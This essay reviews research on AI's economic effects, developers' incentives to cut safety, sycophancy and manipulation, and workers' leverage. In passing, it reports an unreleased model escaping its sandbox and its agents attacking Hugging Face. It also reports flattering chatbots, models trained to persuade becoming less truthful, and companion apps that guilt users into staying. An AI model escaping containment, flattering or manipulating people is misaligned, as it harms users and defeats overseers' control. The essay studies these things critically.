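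Lost spending is more likely to reduce output when wages and prices adjust slowly. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy with this slow adjustment. In the model, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to capitalists, who save more. If the central bank does nothing, sales and investment can fall and unemployment can rise, even though each firm automated to increase its own profit. The same technology produces a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, and within a few years workers also consume more.

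The bank may struggle to do this. At first, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak consumer spending may require interest rates below zero, which the bank in their model cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour as well, though they do not predict a slump. On their account, the trap looks less severe than the fish farmers' problem, because central banks already have a mandate to prevent slumps and some of the tools to do so.

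Even if Albrecht's argument holds and the central bank is competent, workers may not receive the income. If owners buy what workers no longer can, firms keep their sales but the replaced workers are still poorer. The layoff model assumes that firms need ordinary people as customers, which Drago and Laine fear could stop being true.

Other economists think the division of income is the main problem. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), replaced workers move to tasks that AI cannot do, at lower wages, while total output rises. A monopoly supplier of AI would charge more, which would slow AI's spread and reduce output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, by contrast, consider a monopoly that uses AI rather than supplies it, and conclude that it would automate the right amount for owners. Jackson and Kanik prefer to let AI spread, tax the engineers and others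 whose wages it raises, and pay the workers whose wages it lowers.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) simulates economies where prices and wages adjust freely and finds that automation can raise or lower long-run consumption. Consumption falls if automation makes retraining harder, makes much existing equipment obsolete and enriches only a few owners, but rises with larger productivity gains and wider ownership. Bayraktar's rough indicators put the United States near the boundary between these outcomes, but many of the inputs are assumptions rather than estimates, so this is weak evidence for either one.

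### A trap that firms could leave together

If automation is a dominant strategy, firms cannot escape the trap by trusting one another. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) argues that trust could work under some conditions. It models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI. A firm that keeps its specialists can charge more for its work but has to pay their salaries even when business is slow. An automated firm spends less on salaries but sends more of each dollar of sales to an AI supplier outside the region.

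Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales before paying salaries, an automated firm keeps 60 cents, and the team costs $100,000 a year. Keeping the team is more profitable if sales exceed $500,000. If every firm keeps its team, their employees' local spending might raise each firm's sales to $540,000. A firm then earns $332,000 with a team and $324,000 without one, so it keeps the team. If every firm automates, sales might be only $460,000. A firm then earns $268,000 with a team and $276,000 without one, so it stays automated. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm earns $56,000 more when all of them keep their teams.

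Expectations can decide which outcome occurs, since firms that expect a shrinking market have a reason to automate, which shrinks the market. The remedy in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is a tax that lasts as long as replaced workers fail to recover their income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams is enough, and it ends once the teams are back. Banerjee and Wang also find that local ownership may not help, because fees for AI leave the region whoever owns the firms.

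All this depends on people adding enough value alongside AI for customers to pay more, as many lawyers and designers may do today. If AI alone became as good as people working with AI, each firm would automate regardless of what its competitors did, and a temporary payment would no longer be enough to preserve the jobs.

### Automation that barely pays

Economists have other reasons to expect too much automation, most of which apply even to a firm without rivals. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automating a task displaces the people who did it but also lowers costs, which leaves people with more to spend and so creates work elsewhere. "So-so" automation, which is just good enough for firms to adopt, displaces as many people as a brilliant technology would but saves too little to create much other work.

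If a shop replaces ten cashiers, each costing $30,000 a year, with ten self-checkout machines, it saves $10,000 a year if each machine costs $29,000 a year, and $270,000 if each costs $3,000. Ten people lose their jobs in both cases, but the larger saving gives customers or owners more to spend on other people's work.

Taxes can make firms replace employees with machines that would cost more than the employees if neither were taxed. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at only about 5% to 10%. Suppose an employee costs a firm $50,000, of which $10,000 is tax, and an untaxed machine does the same job for $45,000. The firm saves $5,000 by replacing the employee, but the government loses $10,000. Taxing labour and machines more equally would reduce this incentive, and governments could do it without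 estimating lost sales.

Some jobs also pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union or because the firm wants to keep its staff loyal. Firms are most tempted to automate these jobs. If someone earns $80,000 but would produce only $60,000 of value in another job, a machine that costs $70,000 saves the firm $10,000 but costs society $10,000. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi add that displaced workers often cannot borrow while they look for work, so they may have to cut their spending drastically. The firm has no reason to consider this hardship when it decides whether to automate.

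The direction of innovation also matters, because AI developers can build systems that replace a nurse's judgement or systems that let a nurse do some of a doctor's work. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that research has leaned too far towards replacement, partly because it is dominated by a few large technology companies whose business model is built on automation. A developer that invents a new kind of work for people also gets only part of the benefit, since other firms can copy the idea. This misaligned incentive is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can observe the tools that developers chose not to build.

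Better AI saves more for each worker it displaces, which weakens the worry about so-so automation. There are still worries about lost wages and about which tools developers build.

### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses American payroll records from clients of the payroll company ADP. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

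The gap has since grown. In an update with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

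Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 when they also control for interest rates and remote work, at which point it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may have hurt them because graduates do the work it is good at. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that the decline began surprisingly early, given how little AI could do in 2022.

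Broader measures show much less change. In the payroll data, total employment rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a study with Yale's Budget Lab that found the mix of occupations broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, the Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official records and ruled out average effects up to 2024 of more than about 2% on earnings and hours.

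Even studies of young people disagree. Using a monthly government survey of households, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly by the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This result and the payroll result could both be right, since a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. The payroll sample also contains unusually many large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a smaller gap in national surveys.

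The newest figures add to the suspicion that firms are hiring less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall.

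Layoffs that companies attribute to AI remain few. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of about 1,200 in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023, or roughly 0.13% of a workforce of 160 million. Some individual companies have made large cuts. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But a company may prefer to credit AI than admit weak sales, and layoff counts exclude people whom firms never hired.

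### Whether lost spending has hurt other firms

None of these studies tests whether one firm's automation reduces another's sales. They measure jobs, hiring and pay, and fewer jobs could result from ordinary cost-cutting as well as from the layoff trap. In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do find that firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay, which gives some support to the assumption that wages are fixed in the short run.

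Any loss of spending is probably still too small to detect. If AI had caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, total wages would be about 0.7% lower, assuming the people affected would have earned average pay and recovered 30% of it elsewhere. Meanwhile, technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which raises demand.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for this pattern to appear. They propose starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. But people who work in these industries spend little of their income on what those industries sell, so most of the lost sales would be in other industries. A better test would be to find towns where several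 large employers automated at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to local business, and track sales at the towns' shops, restaurants and builders.

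## What AI developers gain by cutting safety and by pleasing users

Companies that build AI would have misaligned incentives even if AI replaced nobody. A developer that spends less time on safety tests can release its model sooner, while other people would bear much of the damage if the model caused a disaster. A developer can also profit from a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, even if this makes them behave worse.

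### Racing to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *x* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

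A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and its AI is now less likely to work in those cases, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

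If *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams each choose complete safety, but five teams each choose *s* = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

The risk also rises when teams learn about their own and their rivals' abilities. With *µ* = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

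| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. If it chose a safety level higher than its lead divided by *e*, the runner-up would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety level at only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

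The teams would do better if they could enforce an agreement to take precautions. In the two-team race with public abilities and *e* = 1, each team starts with a 29% chance of building a working AI. If both took complete precautions, the abler team would still win, and each would start with a 50% chance. Their position is similar to that of the fish farmers, who would all gain if everyone ran a filter.

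More competitors can sometimes lower the risk. If *µ* is 6, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

These percentages illustrate how the race works and are not forecasts. The model has a single prize and no customers, courts or regulators. It also treats every precaution as a delay, although some safety work improves the product, since people will pay more for an AI that reliably follows instructions. Setting *e* to 1 means a team would dislike losing the race as much as a disaster that might kill its own members. Most developers are presumably less hostile than that, and the table shows how much difference this makes.

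### Releasing AI that nobody has checked

A firm can have a reason to neglect safety even if it is not racing anyone. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly because checking takes skilled people's time. More and more tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They argue that using unchecked AI for these tasks becomes "privately rational", because the firm keeps the savings while the public bears much of the risk.

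If an AI agent causes $1 million of damage once in every 10,000 tasks, and the firm using it bears $100,000 of that, the expected damage per task is $100, but the firm's share is only $10. If an expert could catch the error by checking every task, at a cost of $60 each, the firm would save a net $50 per task by skipping the check, while society as a whole would lose a net $40.

Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms liable for such losses. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would expect to lose $100 on each unchecked task, so it would pay for the $60 check. But a firm that owned only $400,000 could never pay more than that, so its expected loss would be $40 a task and it would skip the check again. The legal economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It is most serious for the rare, very large losses that worry people most about AI, because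 these could exceed what even a big company owns. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk and pay the claims.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using a second AI to check the first, a tempting way to save money, can create false confidence because similar systems tend to miss the same errors. They also worry that firms that stop hiring junior staff will later have too few experts to do the checking.

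This argument fits the way people first adopted AI. The earliest popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Agents that work alone for a day produce far more to check. However, checking need not stay difficult everywhere, because a computer can mechanically check mathematical proofs and some software. The gap between what AI can produce and what people can check should therefore be widest in fields like management or medicine, where the consequences of a mistake may take years to appear.

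### What developers promised about safety

Competition openly influences developers' safety policies. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models became more dangerous before its safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds that it "cannot commit" to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

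Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. It said that it often could not establish from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that a single company might find it impossible to put the strictest safeguards in place, and that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to keep it. It acknowledges in the policy that the situation described there, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals go ahead, had not yet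 arisen.

AI companies' safety promises have some value, although Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost, and its new policy promises to maintain or improve them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But these safeguards were fairly cheap. The promise mattered most if keeping it would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic withdrew that part.

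Some of the promises that remain depend on what competitors do. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it promises to match their level of safety, and to delay until it can. This resembles the race model, in which a developer with a bigger lead can take more precautions.

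If these statements are sincere, cutting safety is not a dominant strategy for Anthropic, which resembles the company that would delay a risky product if its rival did the same. To be careful together, developers with such preferences would need only a reliable way to observe one another's precautions, which is easier to arrange than changing what they want. Sharing this information need not have the bad effect that sharing has in the race model, where teams learn about one another's abilities rather than their safety measures. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions hold.

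### What developers did about safety

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test AI. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because of its "critical" cybersecurity capabilities.

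The company had several reasons to act by then. TechSpot notes that just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that did not slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had gone viral. Pausing may also have been less of a sacrifice than at another time. By September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and chips that are not training a new model can often serve customers instead.

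The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause with rival developers. OpenAI has also said it will work with other developers on shared standards and support international rules on when development should slow or stop.

OpenAI's decision about its next model is stronger evidence, because it rested on the company's own tests. At the end of September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether an AI does what its developers and users intend. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in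 *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

These decisions contradict the claim that competition forces every developer to release whatever it has, but they don't refute the race model, in which teams usually take some precautions, though fewer than they would without rivals. We can't observe how careful OpenAI would have been without competitors. Developers' caution would face a harder test if a rival were clearly ahead and about to release something much better. Astra's delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

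### What makes caution pay

Customers have good reason to want a safe AI when its mistakes would hurt them. A bank will not knowingly buy an agent that deletes its records, so a developer that sells to banks has to prevent this. But customers care much less about harm to strangers. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the attack, and the public would be the main victim if someone used a model to make a biological weapon.

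Concern for their reputation gives developers some reason to prevent this harm to outsiders. A company that people blame for an attack may lose staff, investors and political goodwill. A large, well-known developer has a lot to lose this way, but a small one that is far behind may have little reputation to protect. An accident at one company also makes the public suspicious of the others. Because the companies share this damage, each has too little incentive to protect the industry's reputation.

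A lawsuit can make a developer pay for damage to anyone, but only if the victims can prove who caused it and the company can afford to compensate them. Lawsuits work well when an AI agent breaks into an identifiable company's system, but badly for a slow rise in disinformation, which has many causes, or for a catastrophe that may leave no working courts.

Regulation can make every competitor take the same precaution, so that none falls behind by being careful. California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices match the Californian and European requirements. A company is less free to abandon a policy that the law requires it to have. But requiring a company to publish a framework does not ensure that the framework is strict, and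 rivalry between governments gives them a reason to leave the requirement weak.

Developers have stronger incentives to prevent damage that is visible, traceable and modest in size than damage that is hidden, untraceable and large. OpenAI's August slowdown followed an accident that was visible to outsiders and survivable. If the first accident were a catastrophe, developers would have had no smaller one beforehand to warn them.

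### How flattery pays

A developer can profit from flattery because people may use a flattering chatbot more, and so see more advertisements or keep their subscriptions. Flattery can also arise from training. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model becomes more agreeable, even if nobody at the company wants this.

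In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users' ideas so extravagantly that the company began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

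Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with those writers 51% of the time. Random verdicts would have produced about the same figure, so this result could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. But the models were much more approving than human advisers on ordinary questions, which suggests that they do favour the user.

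They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The effects of the flattering version, relative to the critical one, were:

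| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief that one was in the right** | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| **Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship** | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those who received them in the live chat were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

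The main weakness is the comparison between the two chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they told the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would dislike being told that about a real quarrel. A tactful chatbot that mentioned the other person's side might have been nearly as popular as the flattering one. If so, a developer would lose little by building it. The experiments also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not whether they came back the next month or made up with their friends.

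Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' political views more extreme and made them more certain they were right. Participants also preferred these chatbots to ones that challenged them.

### Training AI to win an audience

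A business that pays for an AI may want it to influence somebody else, such as a shopper or a voter. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to do this. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

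The trained models usually won more often against their untrained versions, and usually became less truthful, although their instructions told them to stick to the facts. The results for the variant that used comments were:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales pitches that misrepresent the product** | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Campaign statements with disinformation** | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
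| **Social media posts with disinformation** | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. In sales, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by only about three in every thousand. That is a small change for one shopper, but a company that sent ten million pitches, each to a different person, would mislead about 32,000 more people.

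The results leave some doubt about whether training on winning pitches caused the dishonesty. With the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 0.08 percentage points more often than before, but the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. If the audience had been rewarding dishonesty, we would expect dishonest pitches to win more often. Perhaps any training on a model's own writing makes it slightly less accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help show whether choosing the winners matters.

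The simulated audience also could not return a disappointing product or leave a bad review. El and Zou did show pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims were the reason. In a real market, American law prohibits deceptive selling, and a company that relies on repeat customers has other reasons to avoid it. Political campaigns face weaker checks, because voters who discover a lie after the election cannot take back their votes.

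### When more use means more money

A developer's incentive to keep people chatting depends on whether users or advertisers pay. Suppose it costs 5 cents to answer ten messages. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month goes from 1,000 messages a month to 2,000, the developer spends another $5 and earns nothing extra. If the same person uses a free version that shows an advertisement worth 8 cents every ten messages, the same increase earns the developer an extra $3 after costs. Heavy users can be a burden to a company that charges a flat fee, as OpenAI showed when it stopped selling its most expensive ChatGPT plan because computing power ran short.

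Advertising gives a developer a stronger reason to encourage heavy use, and possibly to favour what advertisers sell. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest plans in February 2026. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it would not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements. Outsiders can easily check for advertisements, but would find it much harder to tell whether a company had made its chatbot slightly more absorbing.

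Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, depend most directly on attachment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In roughly two-fifths, the reply pressured the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased the messages people sent after saying goodbye up to 14-fold. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

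The same tactics made people more likely to say they would leave the app and criticise it to others. A company that wants to keep customers for years therefore has some reason to avoid these tactics, while one that needs high usage figures for its next round of investment may not. Lawsuits have also had an effect. After families sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers, the company in November 2025 stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

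### Whether customers correct the problem

Business customers give developers a reason to make their models frank. A firm that uses AI to review contracts or code loses money if the model praises bad work, and it can test several models before choosing one. Ordinary users may benefit too, because developers often sell the same model to businesses and the public. This protection is weaker when the customer wants the AI to persuade people, as a retailer or a political campaign might, because the customer then gains from the behaviour that harms those people.

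People can also switch to another chatbot or complain. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that complaints can work within days, but complaints can also push a company towards flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If most people prefer a flattering chatbot, a developer that provides one can gain users from its competitors.

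Users also can't object to flattery unless they notice it. People mocked the April 2025 update because its flattery was absurd. Cheng and colleagues tested an earlier version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, and used its replies as examples of flattery in their experiments. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to measure flattery before releasing a model. If developers had to publish the results, people who wanted honest advice could at least find out which models give it.

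## What leverage is, and whether losing it is a harm

ChatGPT's users have some leverage over OpenAI because they can switch to another chatbot. The larger argument about AI is that most people will lose this kind of leverage over employers and governments. How bad that would be depends on what leverage is, and on whether people who live well still need it.

### What an institution stands to lose

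A group's leverage over an institution depends on how much the institution would lose if the group withheld its cooperation. The loss is larger if the cooperation is valuable, if the institution can't quickly switch to a good alternative, and if the group can hold out together for a long time. An institution will usually grant a demand if refusing would harm it more than agreeing, and refuse it otherwise.

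Imagine two technicians at a dairy. Each earns $200 a day and runs a machine that brings in $5,000 a day, so the dairy loses $4,800 for each day one of them is absent. Each goes on strike for a one-off bonus of $10,000. An agency can replace the first technician tomorrow, so the dairy refuses and loses only $4,800. Nobody else understands the second technician's machine, and training a replacement would take 90 days. Losing her would cost $432,000, so the dairy pays the bonus.

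Her leverage also depends on how long she can live without wages. If the dairy knows that her savings will run out after two days, it can wait until then, losing $9,600 but keeping the $10,000. An AI system that could run her machine starting tomorrow would put her in the first technician's position even if the dairy never bought it, so people can lose leverage before anyone loses a job.

Before the strike, the two technicians had the same income, the same legal right to strike and the same vote, but different leverage. A skilled slave in ancient Rome had almost no legal rights, but may have had some leverage over a master who could not easily replace him. People can also have a political voice without leverage, since a government can invite comments on a new law and ignore them all.

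Being useful is not enough to give a group leverage either. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* notes that the number of horses and similar animals in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, as engines replaced them. Farmers in 1900 would have lost a great deal if their horses had stopped working, but the horses had no leverage because they could not organise a strike or make demands.

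People can do both, though not always easily. In the sixteenth century Étienne de La Boétie argued that subjects who keep a despot in power by obeying and paying taxes could simply stop. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this a fallacy, because each subject obeys expecting the others to obey, and there may be no plan that would let each expect the others to stop. A union gives workers such a plan. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that companies which use algorithms to set pay, hire people and monitor their work are changing labour markets faster than workers can organise. If so, AI can reduce workers' leverage even where it replaces none of them.

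### Where leverage comes from

Work is only one source of leverage, and AI would have to do something different to weaken each of the others.

| Source | What the institution could lose | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Output | It does the job about as well and as cheaply, and employers can switch to it quickly |
| **Taxes** | Revenue | AI companies and machines can supply most of the state's income |
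| **Military service** | Armed force | Machines can fight and guard on the orders of a few people |
| **Strike and revolt** | Production and public order | It keeps essential services running, or finds the organisers before they act |
| **Votes** | Office | It helps politicians win without serving voters, or stay in power without winning |
| **Spending** | Sales | Firms can earn as much from other firms, the state or a few rich buyers |
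| **Ownership** | Capital, and control of companies | New AI businesses outgrow what people already own, or owners can no longer supervise those who run their companies |

Replacing lost income does not necessarily replace lost leverage. Like Drago and Laine, *Position* (2026) warns about states that live on revenue from AI, and it urges governments to tax AI tokens before losing their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for generous benefits, but it would also make the state's revenue depend more on the use of AI and less on people's wages, which is the change the paper warns about.

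Soldiers have leverage because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators have needed supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to a dictator could remove this need. It could do so only if it worked reliably and obeyed orders that many soldiers would refuse. Military AI might instead restrain a dictator if developers built it to reject unlawful orders and rulers could not change this.

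People may keep the vote even after their work stops giving them leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. By contrast, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, then the main consumers, and finally most of the electorate. The last step requires somebody to give robots the vote, so AI's abilities alone would not bring it about.

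### Kindness that might not last

The most common reason to value leverage is instrumental. Without it, people cannot rely on good treatment, because a government that cares about its citizens this year may not care about them later. Suppose a caring government has a 2% chance each year of becoming neglectful. If citizens can do nothing about neglect once it begins, they have a 36% chance of still having a caring government after 50 years and a 13% chance after 100 years. If they have enough leverage that a neglectful government has a 20% chance each year of being replaced by a caring one, they will spend about 9% of their time under neglect in the long run. That share may be lower still if the threat of removal makes governments less likely to become neglectful.

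On this view, leverage is valuable only for what it prevents. If courts or moral conviction made the government treat people just as well, losing leverage would do no harm. One group's leverage can also be bad for other people. If the only engineers who can run a city's water supply threaten to stop work, they might win a fair wage or extort a fortune, and residents would have reason to want a way to replace them.

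### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit thinks dependence is bad even when it leads to no mistreatment. In the republican tradition he defends, which goes back to ancient Rome, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if he never does. An employer who could fire an employee for her political opinions may let her say what she likes, but she still needs the employer's permission to speak.

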